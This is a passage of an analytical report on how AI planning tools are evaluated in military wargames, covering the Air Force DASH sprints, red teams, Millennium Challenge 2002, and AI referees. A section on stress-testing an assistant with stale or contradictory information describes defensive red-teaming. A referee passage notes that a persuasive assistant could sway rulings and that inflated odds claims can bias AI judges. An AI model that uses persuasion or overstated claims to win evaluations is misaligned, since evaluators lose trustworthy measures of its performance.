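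### DASH-1: seven times faster

In each DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), programmers from several companies and the Air Force wrote tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The organisers then compared results with and without the tools. Battle managers solve problems in minutes, so the results apply only loosely to a brigade staff that has 16 hours to plan.

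In the first sprint, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, five teams of programmers wrote software to help operators see their options on the battlefield, such as attacking an enemy unit or rescuing a friendly one. Henley (2025) reported in an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that average decision time fell seven-fold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error".

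These figures come from two different comparisons. The seven-fold figure describes people using the tools, while the counts of problems and solutions describe the software. The fast decisions and the many valid solutions may therefore not have occurred together.

Everyone also played the scenarios in the same order. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a mixed staff of Americans and Canadians who first played a scenario without AI and then played a "similar but not identical" one with it. By the second scenario they knew the task and each other, and that scenario may have been easier. Practice alone is unlikely to make a staff seven times faster, but it could explain part of the gain, and we can't tell from this design how much.

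The organisers could not easily have let half the staff start with the tools, because the programmers were still writing them during the sprint. They could have added a third scenario at the end, again without AI. If the staff had then slowed to nearly its original pace, practice would have explained little of the gain in speed. The operators also advised the programmers during the sprint, so the tools may have suited them better than they would suit other operators.

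### DASH-2: the cost of checking

In the second sprint, in the summer of 2025, seven teams wrote tools to choose the best weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gave this as a 400-fold difference in speed, since people took about 320 seconds per option and the AI about 0.8 seconds.

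This calculation treats an option as finished when it appears on the screen. But the general also said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. If an officer takes one minute to check each option, the software's time per option rises to 60.8 seconds, and the advantage is

$$\frac{320}{0.8 + 60} \approx 5.3.$$

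So if checking takes one minute, the gain falls from 400-fold to five-fold. The five-fold figure depends almost entirely on that assumed minute.

| Checking time per AI option | Speed advantage over people |
|---|---|
| none | 400-fold |
| 10 seconds | 30-fold |
| 1 minute | 5.3-fold |
| 3 minutes | 1.8-fold |
| 5 minutes 19 seconds | none |

If human plans also take a minute each to check, the advantage is about six-fold (380/60.8) rather than five-fold, so the conclusion hardly changes. Even five-fold is a large gain. A commander who wants three options would have them, checked, in just over three minutes instead of sixteen. Making the software faster would add almost nothing, because checking now takes nearly all the time. Henley reported in the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that two companies' tools had each produced more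 than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At a minute per solution, one officer would need more than 100 hours to check either set.

A minute may also be too short to check a plan. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general's example was a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. The weapon might be a sound choice in clear weather, so the checker has to know how its sensor works and remember the forecast. An officer checking ten such plans in ten minutes could easily miss the problem.

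In the release, Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", while the general said that some of its plans would not work. Both can be right, because people make unworkable plans too, but neither gave the human error rate. Even if the software and people have the same error rate, whichever produces more options will tend to produce more bad ones. If 70% of options are valid in both cases, a set of ten contains three bad options on average, and a set of three contains about one.

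The 70% is one tool's actual score, taken from the release. Henley added that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised it above 90%. That higher score is a forecast, because the team worked out the adjustment after seeing the tool's mistakes. Confirming it would require testing the adjusted tool on a new set of targets.

### DASH-3: the best tool against the operators

The third sprint, in September 2025, covered broader problems, including planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those by American, Canadian and British operators. The operators took about 19 minutes, while AI tools could generate a COA in under a minute.

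The 97% belongs to the best of seven teams' tools, whereas the 48% covers the operators in general. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the tools are equally good. Suppose that each of seven tools has a true success rate of 80% and that each solves 20 problems, about the number in DASH-2. The average score will be 16, but some tools will be lucky and others unlucky. If F(k) is the chance that a single tool solves k problems or fewer, the expected score of the best one is

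$$\sum_{k=0}^{19}\left(1 - F(k)^7\right) \approx 18.25,$$

or about 91%. Eleven of those percentage points above 80 are pure luck. The cure is to run the winning tool again on new problems and report the second score.

Luck of this kind cannot explain the whole gap in DASH-3. If all seven tools had been no better than the operators, with a true rate of 48%, the best would have scored about 63% on 20 problems. The best tool was almost certainly better than the operators at these problems under these conditions, though its true rate may be some way below 97%. Henley didn't give an average for all seven tools, which would be a fairer comparison with the operators' 48%.

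The conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who heads the team behind DASH, listed several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had an hour for the problems, were deliberately put under stress, and worked with made-up performance data instead of the classified figures they knew.

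Both sides received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets on missiles, jammers and their chances of success. The operators had to absorb it and recall it under pressure. The developers of the winning tool reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance by hand so that their software could use them. Part of the tool's lead may therefore be due to the reworked data. To find out, the organisers could have given the operators the same reworked tables on paper. They could also have counted the developers' hours, because in a real crisis somebody would have to prepare the data before the tool could produce a plan in one minute.

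Ohlund had a reason for each of these choices. His programme aims to connect the Air Force and Space Force, and eventually all the services, so its operators will have to deal with problems outside their speciality. Real battle managers don't wait calmly for the next problem, and he wanted the same pressure in the experiment. Using unclassified data allowed six companies to take part, because approving new software for classified networks can take months. It also made it easier for allies to join.

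These are good reasons for testing whether software can help people working outside their expertise, but they make the experiment a poor guide to how AI compares with a skilled staff. The 48% is a plausible figure for air specialists facing unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data in a hurry. Nobody tested an experienced joint staff on its own network, which might do much better.

Because of limits in the simulation, people introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could cope with a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, which is the mistake the general described after DASH-2. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed that mistake.

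The 97% in DASH-3's headline is for COAs from the software, so it compares AI with people, not people using AI with people working without it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who worked with the tools, called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her comment suggests that operators would have corrected some of the tools' mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well people and tools planned together. In the British trial, credible suggestions did not measurably improve what people did with them.

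Generating COAs is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes by hand, the whole plan would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7% of that time. The steps surely differ in length, so this is only an illustration, but a headquarters should time the whole process before expecting plans 90% sooner.

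Some basic facts about DASH-3's control arm are missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for testers to report how many people were in a human comparison, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences in conditions. Ohlund openly described the conditions in DASH-3 and gave some idea of the operators' qualifications. Neither he nor Henley said how many operators or plans there were, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software. The 48% figure would be a very rough estimate if it came from six operators, but a fairly solid one if it came from sixty.

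The Air Force has continued the series in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quoted Ohlund on a "significant acceleration" in a follow-on event in May, while the data analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on another sprint in September.

### The call for routine comparisons

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a short policy paper from 2026, urges the Pentagon to require every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without AI agents and record how each staff worked. The company argues that senior leaders lack credible proof of which tools improve the speed of planning, the quality of COAs or the staff's grasp of risk. The gaps in the DASH results and the staff college tests support this claim.

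The same paper calls for an "aggressive, force-wide surge" in experiments with AI, which would bring more business to vendors like Scale AI. The proposal can still be a good one, since a vendor also takes a risk when it asks for a control arm, but vendors should not choose the measures, grade the plans or prepare data for one side only. It would help to have the Joint Staff set the framework for the trials and the Pentagon's own testing office share in setting the standards, as the paper proposes.

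These comparisons will become harder to arrange as wargames use more AI. Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force plans to use its AI tools to explore courses of action for both Blue and Red. If both sides receive a new tool in the same game, analysts can learn little about either tool from a Blue victory. For a fair comparison, Red would need to have the same tool, or none, against both the Blue staff with AI and the Blue staff without it.

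Adding a control staff that plans without AI also doubles the number of planners, and few wargames could find enough for more than one pair of staffs. Analysts can conclude almost nothing from one pair. But if twenty wargames each ran one, with similar tools and the same measures, analysts could pool the results from all twenty pairs, which is more than any single headquarters can supply.

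## Using red teams against the plan and the tool

When two staffs plan against the same opponent, the result depends on how hard that opponent tries to win. If Red only defends the bridge as its doctrine prescribes, almost any sensible plan will get the brigade across, and an assistant that copes badly with surprises will look as good as one that copes well. Testers make the problem harder by using a red team of people or software, which may try either to defeat the plan or to expose the tool's weaknesses.

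A red team that plays the enemy tries to stop the brigade from crossing the river. It attacks the plan whether the officers or the assistant wrote it, so it tests how well they respond to an opponent together. A red team that tests the tool gives the assistant incomplete, outdated or contradictory information, or a mission that its developers didn't anticipate, and checks whether the assistant recognises the problem.

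An assistant can do well in one test and badly in the other. It may flag every outdated report but keep proposing the same plan after the enemy has changed its approach. Another may adapt well to the enemy, but only when its information is fresh. If testers feed the assistant old reports during a game in which Red is also trying to deceive Blue, and Blue reacts too late, nobody can tell whether the old reports or the deception caused the delay. It is better to test the tool separately, before the game.

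### Testing the tool with bad information

For the bridge mission, the testers could take a packet of documents that the assistant handles well and make several copies, each with one change. In one copy, the report on the river's depth is three days old. In another, two patrols disagree about the ford. A third lacks the list of fuel stocks, and in a fourth the task is to plan the evacuation of a flooded town, although the assistant was built for combat planning. The testers write down in advance what a good response to each copy would be, such as giving the report's date, pointing out the disagreement, asking for the list, or warning that the task is outside the assistant's scope.

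The red team runs the original packet and each altered copy through the tool several times, because a language model's answers vary. If a mistake is just as common with the original packet, the change did not cause it. The team uses an isolated copy of the tool, with the owner's permission. Afterwards, officers can work with the faulty drafts under time pressure to see whether they catch the mistakes. An invented fuel figure, for example, does less damage if the supply officer always checks fuel.

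The testers should also check that each change reaches the tool. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, describe a setting in their own test software that was meant to change how a scenario was framed. The software stored the setting but never used it, so a test of the setting's influence on the plans returned exactly zero. A tester could easily have mistaken that result for evidence that the planner was robust.

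### Giving Red a free hand

A team playing the enemy needs aims of its own. "Oppose the crossing" is a poor instruction because it confines Red to fighting at the river. If Red's aim is to keep the division from reaching the city beyond the river for three days, Red can defend the bridge, give it up and fight later, or attack the brigade's supplies. Red should also be free to depart from the doctrine Blue's intelligence officers have studied, provided its forces could really carry out its orders.

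Red should learn both during and between games. Between turns, it reviews what Blue did and may change its plan. Between games, it can look for patterns, such as the assistant nearly always recommending that the reserve stay near the main road. A real enemy that faced many staffs using the same software could do the same. But Red gets harder to beat as it learns, so staffs with and without the assistant have to face it at the same stages of its learning.

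Before play starts, the organisers write down what control, the team that runs the game, may overrule. Reasonable grounds include safety, physically impossible moves, and an outcome that would end the game too early to answer the sponsor's question. They also agree that, in the last case, control will record the result as it stands, go back to an earlier position, and treat what follows as a new game.

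Lastly, someone logs the time of each relevant report, each output of the assistant and each decision by the staff. Without this log, the after-action review has to rely on the officers' memory of when they realised something was wrong.

### A change on turn three

Suppose two staffs, one with the assistant and one without, play the bridge mission against the same Red. For two turns Red defends the bridge, as both staffs expect. On turn three it leaves a small force there and moves most of its troops upstream towards the ford. Red's commander has agreed to make this move in both games so that the staffs face the same surprise. After that, the commander is free to do anything.

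Timing starts at 10:00, when each staff receives the first report that doesn't fit a defence of the bridge, because nobody can notice a change before there is some evidence of it. Three graders have already listed ten things a good revised plan should do, and they mark the revisions without knowing which staff wrote them.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notices the change | 10:30 | 10:20 |
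| Assistant's summary shows the change | 10:45 | – |
| Staff issues a revised plan | 11:10 | 11:40 |
| Points covered by the revision | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Officers took 30 minutes to notice Red's move with the assistant and 20 without it. After that, they took 40 minutes to revise the plan with it and 80 without. If the testers had recorded only the total time, they would have reported that the assistant saved half an hour. However, the revised plan was worse with the assistant, and the officers using it noticed Red's move 15 minutes before the software did. One pair of games proves little, but it gives the developers a reason to investigate how the assistant updates its picture of the enemy.

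Testers who measure how quickly the tool detects a change in Red's plan also need to count false alarms on turns when the plan did not change. Otherwise, a tool that reports a change every turn would always get an excellent detection time.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a Red team's freedom concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American experiment that combined computer simulation with real troops. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), it cost $250 million and had 13,500 participants. Congress ordered the experiment, and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded a Red force of 90 people against a Blue force of 350. Before the experiment began, General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said publicly that it was free play and that Red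 could win.

Blue opened with an ultimatum that Red could not accept. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He fired missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. By Zenko's account, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. Kernan had the exercise's controllers refloat the fleet.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a report written for the organisers and declassified in 2024, gives the critics' case in detail. Control officially ruled that four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says control reached this figure by working backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. The rules for night fighting changed repeatedly within a few days, and one version let Blue, but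 not Red, start combat on land at night. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's staff. Control had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them. When Blue found it lacked the strength to take four defended islands, control scripted a surrender on two of them.

In response, General Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that an experiment can be adjusted to see what results, whereas an exercise is closer to free play (Nextgov, 2002). The organisers also faced a practical constraint, because the airborne troops and marines taking part had only a 36-hour window for their landings and would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk. Kernan told Zenko that he didn't have much choice.

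Kernan also questioned whether Red's success was realistic. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) reports his argument that in a real operation the whole fleet would probably not have been so close to shore, where it was within range of Red's weapons and could not make full use of its defences. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, likewise points out that a real carrier group can move freely and hide. It also says it is sensible to learn from an early upset, reset the game and carry on.

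The defence of the reset is convincing. Blue benefited from it, because its commander applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off later ones. But the reset doesn't justify what followed. Telling Red where to put its air defences and when to surrender meant that Blue no longer faced a real opponent. Officials still announced that the experiment had validated all 11 major concepts. Van Riper had a grievance and had been sceptical of the concepts from the start, but the command itself conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that control had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

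The organisers could have recorded the first attack as a win for Red under the stated conditions, with a note on the fleet's position, and then run the rest, including the landings, as a rehearsal for the troops. In his report, Van Riper rated how much almost every restriction would affect the assessment, from "minor" to "very significant". He rated the lack of independent reporters in the game's news coverage as minor, and the loss of a thinking enemy as very significant. Testers of a planning tool can copy this method by keeping the same kind of log for every ruling that overrides Red, and they can leave the affected turns out of the results.

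### Software as the enemy

Good human Red players are scarce, and they get tired. The US Marine Corps is now trying out a software opponent in its Mindgame tournament. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported in October that service members, government civilians and contractors could apply to play online against an AI system built by the company Strategy Robot. The games involve drone swarms and carrier groups. The Marine Corps says the opponent follows no script and adapts its courses of action during play. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet.

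The results will mainly show how strong the software is against volunteers in one commercial simulation. The tournament does not compare staffs planning with and without AI. It could still produce evidence about learning, because players get a language model that discusses their games with them afterwards. If the organisers gave the model to a randomly chosen half of the players, they could measure whether it helps people adapt to the opponent.

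Software can become very strong in a game with fixed rules and hidden information. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a system called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at the board game Stratego 15 games to one, with four draws. Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself, and it works by estimating the identities of the enemy's hidden pieces and searching the likely positions.

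The lessons an AI learns from a military simulation are less reliable than those it learns from Stratego, because the simulation's rules only approximate war. In Millennium Challenge, a flaw in the linked simulations prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When Van Riper's naval expert learned of the flaw, he removed all the hits by air-launched missiles and concluded that Blue would have lost one fewer ship. Software that plays millions of games would probably find such a flaw and build its strategy around it. So when an AI Red wins in an unexpected way, someone has to check whether the move would work outside the simulation.

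Vidra and colleagues studied a more modest use of software, in which Red considers several plans before choosing one. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, has 50 artificial scenarios, including a maritime blockade and a humanitarian evacuation. A program writes one Blue plan for each and gives every plan a quality score

$$q = 0.5e - 0.3c - 0.2r,$$

where e is the plan's effectiveness, c its cost and r its risk. Blue's advantage is then

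$$\frac{q_{\text{Blue}} - q_{\text{Red}} + 2}{4},$$

so 0.5 means that the plans are equally good. When Red drew a single plan at random, Blue's advantage averaged 0.516 and Blue won 92% of the simulated battles. When Red drew eight plans and used the one with the highest score, the advantage fell to 0.485 and Blue's win rate to 82%.

Part of this result follows from the setup, because the best of eight random plans will nearly always score higher than a single one, and a higher Red score automatically lowers Blue's advantage. Red also picked the plan that was best in general, not the one that best exploited Blue's weaknesses. The drop in the win rate is five battles out of 50. Even if all five changes went against Blue, the sign test gives p = 0.0625, just short of significance.

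The benchmark is more useful for deciding how many enemy responses to try.

| Red plans considered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |

About half of the total drop came from adding a second plan. Nobody has tested whether real planning follows a similar pattern. If it does, a staff that plays its plan against only one enemy response would gain a lot from trying a second, while going from eight responses to sixteen would help much less.

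### Software as the critic

The Pentagon's Thunderforge planning programme uses AI agents mainly to criticise war plans. *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, beSpacific's extract from an IEEE Spectrum article, describes agents that examine a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. Scale AI leads the work for the Defense Innovation Unit, with Microsoft and Anduril.

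US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in June 2025, during the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staffs plan against a simulated enemy. Shortly beforehand, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*) that the command would use the tools to assess courses of action. No public results show whether the agents' criticisms were correct or improved any plan. The exercise was also poorly suited to testing this, because it counted towards certifying the command's units as ready for combat, which discourages staffs from risking new methods.

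To judge a critic, testers need to know how many of its objections were right, how much time officers spent on the wrong ones, and which weaknesses it missed. Suppose the agents raise 40 objections to the river crossing and an officer needs five minutes to check each. Checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of the 16 hours available, which may be worthwhile if eight are valid. Red then attacks the plan and exploits three weaknesses, only one of which was on the agents' list. The testers now know that the critic missed the other two, which they could not have learned by counting its objections.

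A revised plan isn't necessarily better, either. In another part of the COA-Bench study, five programs proposed Blue plans, others attacked them, and a final program revised the best two in response to the strongest criticism. It chose a revised plan in 76% of the scenarios, but the revisions reduced the measured pressure from Red by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. Vidra and colleagues used simple random programs, not language models, so Thunderforge's agents may do much better. They could be checked the same way, by playing Red against the plan before and after the criticism.

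Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge, has warned that language models can produce a convincing plan that, on closer inspection, sends a warship through Australia. A map program can catch that error automatically. A plan whose steps are all possible but together accomplish nothing is much harder to catch. Goodman said some output looks thoughtful until someone questions the reasoning behind it.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an eBook, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary, describes the finding more narrowly, reporting that a leading defence research organisation found that planning teams completed *mission analysis* 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

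The 36% cut applies only to mission analysis, which is one planning step. If that step takes the brigade five of its 16 hours, the cut saves 1.8 hours, or about 11% of the total. The use of control groups is encouraging, but neither page names the research organisation or gives the number of teams, their training or the way graders judged quality. The 36% therefore remains a vendor's claim until the study design is public.

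### Many opponents with the same blind spots

An AI Red can play at any hour and in many versions, so a staff could face a cautious enemy in the morning and a reckless one in the afternoon. But these enemies may all make the same mistakes as Blue's assistant. If both rely on a model that wrongly treats a ford as passable for heavy trucks, Red won't plan on Blue's trucks getting stuck there.

A simple calculation shows what extra opponents can and can't achieve. Suppose 30% of the weaknesses in Blue's plans are invisible to the model behind both Blue's assistant and Red, and that each game against the AI has a 20% chance of exposing any one of the others. After n games, assuming that the games are independent, the share of weaknesses found is on average

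$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.8^n).$$

In an invented example, an AI red team finds 14% of the weaknesses in one game, 62% in ten and almost exactly 70% in a hundred, after which further games add nothing. If a human team with different blind spots then plays once and has a 40% chance of finding any given weakness, the total rises to 82%. A headquarters can therefore benefit from using both, because the AI can make many attempts and people can find weaknesses that it never will.

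Human Reds can share Blue's assumptions too, especially if they went to the same staff college. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers assumed that Red would behave like Blue and switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed Red's communications network. Van Riper had planned to rely on couriers and long-standing personal understandings between commanders, because Blue could intercept phones.

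Using a different company's model for Red should help somewhat, though models trained on much the same texts may share many errors. The danger is greatest when AI has several roles in one game. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment the centre held on 28 November 2025 that brought AI into every aspect of a wargame at once. Such an experiment can quickly show what language models can do, but if one model fills every role, there is no independent player or referee to catch its errors.

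A headquarters can measure how much an AI Red and a human Red overlap by giving both the same five or six plans, having them work separately, and comparing the weaknesses they exploit. If the AI finds nine of the ten weaknesses that the humans found, the headquarters can reasonably leave most of the routine games to software. If it finds only three, more games against the same AI will mostly expose those three again.

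## Refereeing the game

Red may find the weak point in a plan, but the weakness shows up in the game only if the referee rules that Red's attack worked. Suppose the staff with the assistant sends a battalion across the ford at night. No soldiers actually cross the river, so the referee has to decide whether the battalion reached the far bank. Wargamers call this decision **adjudication**. If the referee rules that the battalion got across, it takes the bridge from behind and the assistant's plan looks bold and successful, but otherwise the same plan looks reckless. The results of testing a planning tool therefore always depend on the referee's rulings as well as on the tool.

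### Four ways to decide a move

Burns's *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide for game designers at the US Naval War College, distinguishes three methods of refereeing by how much freedom the referee has. In **rigid adjudication**, the referee applies fixed rules and data, as in chess. In **free adjudication**, the referee relies on professional judgement, like a judge at an art show. In **semi-rigid adjudication**, the referee works out a result from the rules but may change or overrule it. Fixed rules limit the referee's bias, but they work badly for moves that nobody foresaw. The college often uses free adjudication because its games tend to cover whole campaigns, which depend more on expert judgement.

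A panel can also judge how likely a move is to succeed. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a method that the British wargamer Tom Mouat usually uses in professional games. Each member privately estimates the chance of success, they all reveal their estimates at once, and the median becomes the odds.

The brigade's referee could resolve the night crossing in any of these ways with a 20-sided die, where each face is worth five percentage points. Suppose the rulebook gives a night crossing of an unguarded ford a 60% chance of success, and adds five points for each advantage and subtracts five for each disadvantage. This way of adjusting the chance is common, and Mouat (2025) sets it out in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*. Scouts have marked the route and there is no moon, but the river is rising, so the chance is 65%. The referee rolls a 9.

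| Method | Chance of success | Roll needed | Result of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 65% | 8 or more | battalion crosses |
| Semi-rigid | 60% | 9 or more | battalion crosses |
| Free | 45% | 12 or more | battalion turns back |
| Panel | 60% | 9 or more | battalion crosses |

The semi-rigid referee started from the rulebook's 65% but thought the penalty for the rising river should be doubled. The free referee didn't use the rulebook and settled on 45% after remembering a night crossing that had gone badly. The five panel members estimated 10%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and the panel used the median, 60%. The average, 52%, would have required an 11, and the crossing would have failed because of the single 10% estimate.

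The die adds luck, which Mouat defends because little in war is certain, though he notes that many successful games do without it. In a comparison of staffs, luck can easily hide the tool's effect. If two staffs attempt the same crossing with a 60% chance of success and the referee rolls separately for each, they get different results 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. To avoid this, the referee can use the same roll for both. Recording the odds along with the result also helps, because testers can then compare each plan's chances of success. Mouat recommends asking for percentages instead of words, since no adjective means a 30% chance to most people.

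Burns also separates closed adjudication, in which the referees decide alone, from open adjudication, in which both sides attend and settle the results in a discussion. Closed adjudication is safer for testing a planning tool, because in an open discussion a staff whose assistant writes persuasive arguments could win rulings without a better plan.

### The referee as the dominant player

The glossary of the Naval War College's 2013 handbook describes the referee as an "impartial judge". In *Adjudication*, an article published the same year in the college's journal, Stephen Downes-Martin (2013) wrote that it is incorrect to believe referees are impartial controllers. He had made the argument in speaker's notes for a 2011 conference, while he was a professor at the college.

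Downes-Martin argued that in a game about a tank battle, physics and the records of past fighting limit what the referee can decide. There are no such records for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because there has probably never been one. The referee therefore has to decide what could happen, what did happen, and what each side hears about it, and the players can respond only to what the referee describes. Downes-Martin concluded that referees are the dominant players, who make up the rules as they go "from a position of ignorance". He didn't think expert advisers solve the problem, because if they understand the situation better than the players do, they should be playing instead.

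He also cited psychological research suggesting that experienced people are overconfident in unfamiliar situations. None of that research was about referees, so it is a weaker part of his case than the argument about who controls the players' information, which doesn't depend on referees being overconfident.

He proposes analysing the referee's moves in the same way as the players'. Before the bridge game, an analyst could ask the referee how likely a night crossing is to succeed and what each staff will probably do. During the game, the analyst would note the reason for each ruling, and afterwards look for patterns. This is still necessary when both staffs have the same referee. A referee who distrusts night crossings may apply the same standard to both staffs, but this would disadvantage the staff with the assistant if it alone chose the ford.

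Downes-Martin also wanted analysts to study why players made their decisions, because people are poor at predicting what they would do in a real crisis. A test of a planning tool must also examine the decisions themselves, because it compares plans, but the reasons depend much less on the referee. For example, a staff that saw the river rising and prepared a second route planned well, even if the referee then turned the battalion back.

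All this matters more for some moves than for others. The brigade can look up the bridge's weight limit and measure how many vehicles can cross it in an hour. But no table shows whether Red's commander will believe the feint along the road, so the referee has to rely on opinion.

### Epstein's test of AI referees

In October 2026 Daniel Epstein, a researcher at Monash University in Australia who also runs a wargaming consultancy, published a test of how much rulings change when an AI makes them. The test used 378 actions from nine games of an exercise his consultancy had built. The exercise is about AI agents that broke into a company's servers, and its roles include investigators, a regulator and rival laboratories. A script fixed every action in advance, so no player reacted to a ruling.

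For each action, the player states the odds of success and lists arguments for and against. The rulebook turns the stated odds into a target for a 20-sided die:

$$\text{target} = \frac{100 - \text{stated percentage}}{5} + 1.$$

The referee then adds a bonus to the roll, based mainly on how far the arguments for outnumber those against. In one case a player claimed a 60% chance, which gave a target of 9, and the bonus was 2. The roll was 10, so the total of 12 passed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rulebook, set a target of 12 and gave no bonus for the same action, so the same roll of 10 failed.

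Epstein kept all the actions and die rolls the same and changed only who set the target. The target came from the rulebook, an AI that could adjust the rulebook's figure, an AI deciding alone, or a panel of four AIs made by different companies. The single judges were Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. About six weeks later, he had each of them rule on the same actions again and counted how many outcomes changed.

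| Judge | Adjusting the rulebook | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An AI that starts from a fixed figure should vary less than one without it, as Epstein expected. The new result is the size of the difference. In all nine games, both judges were at least as consistent when they adjusted the rulebook as when they decided alone. Copying the rulebook does not fully explain their consistency, because Claude was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16% of rulings, compared with Gemini's 93%.

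Replacing Claude with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes when the judges adjusted the rulebook and 17.5% when they decided alone. Both figures are only about three percentage points higher than we would expect from how often the judges disagreed with themselves, and nine games are too few to confirm such a small gap. So a tester who lets an AI rule freely may gain little from choosing the AI carefully.

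The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total. The panel passed 279 actions, compared with 271 under the rulebook, so a tester who checked a referee for bias by counting passes would have found nothing wrong.

Epstein hypothesizes that such changes matter most when a finding rests on few rulings, though he had only four findings to compare. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, rests on 15 rulings. In the exercise's published results this happened in six of the nine games, but with the panel's rulings it would have happened in all nine. Each judge that Epstein ran twice also gave a different count the second time. Another finding, that the parties adopted a condition for releasing future agents, rests on 190 rulings. It held in all nine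 games with every referee, except in one repeat run, where it held in eight.

Two safeguards borrowed from human panels did not work. Wargamers often treat a wide spread of estimates as a sign of a doubtful ruling, but the spread of the four AIs' estimates was unrelated to whether the panel departed from the rulebook. The AIs could also answer "not sure", but none did in any of the 1,511 rulings.

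Epstein did not measure which rulings were right. The exercise has no correct answers, and no human referees ruled on the same actions. Consistent rulings can still be wrong, as they would be under a rulebook that always lets heavy trucks cross a muddy ford. We also can't tell from his figures whether an experienced officer would change fewer rulings than the AIs did. Some of the changes may come from updates to the models during the six weeks between runs. Changed rulings could have a larger effect in a live game, because a different ruling on the third turn alters every move that follows.

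His rulebook would also be a poor choice for testing a planning tool, because the player's own claim sets the target. An assistant that claims a 90% chance for its plan gets a target of 3, while one that honestly claims 60% gets a target of 9. The judges that adjusted the rulebook's figure still followed the player's claim fairly closely, with correlations between the claimed odds and their targets of −0.60 to −0.93, where −1 would mean that the claim determined the target. The correlation was −0.14 to −0.41 for the AIs deciding alone and close to zero for the panel. Some of the consistency may therefore have come from deferring to the player. The brigade should use base chances that neither staff can influence, like the 60% for the night crossing.

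### AI referees in practice

Instructors at the US Army War College have used language models to help referee Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Three members of the college describe this in *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (War Room, 2025). Each team of students briefed the instructors and handed in a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The instructors discussed the main results and loaded both plans into the model with the scenario and course material. They then asked the model where the plans conflicted and what outcome it recommended.

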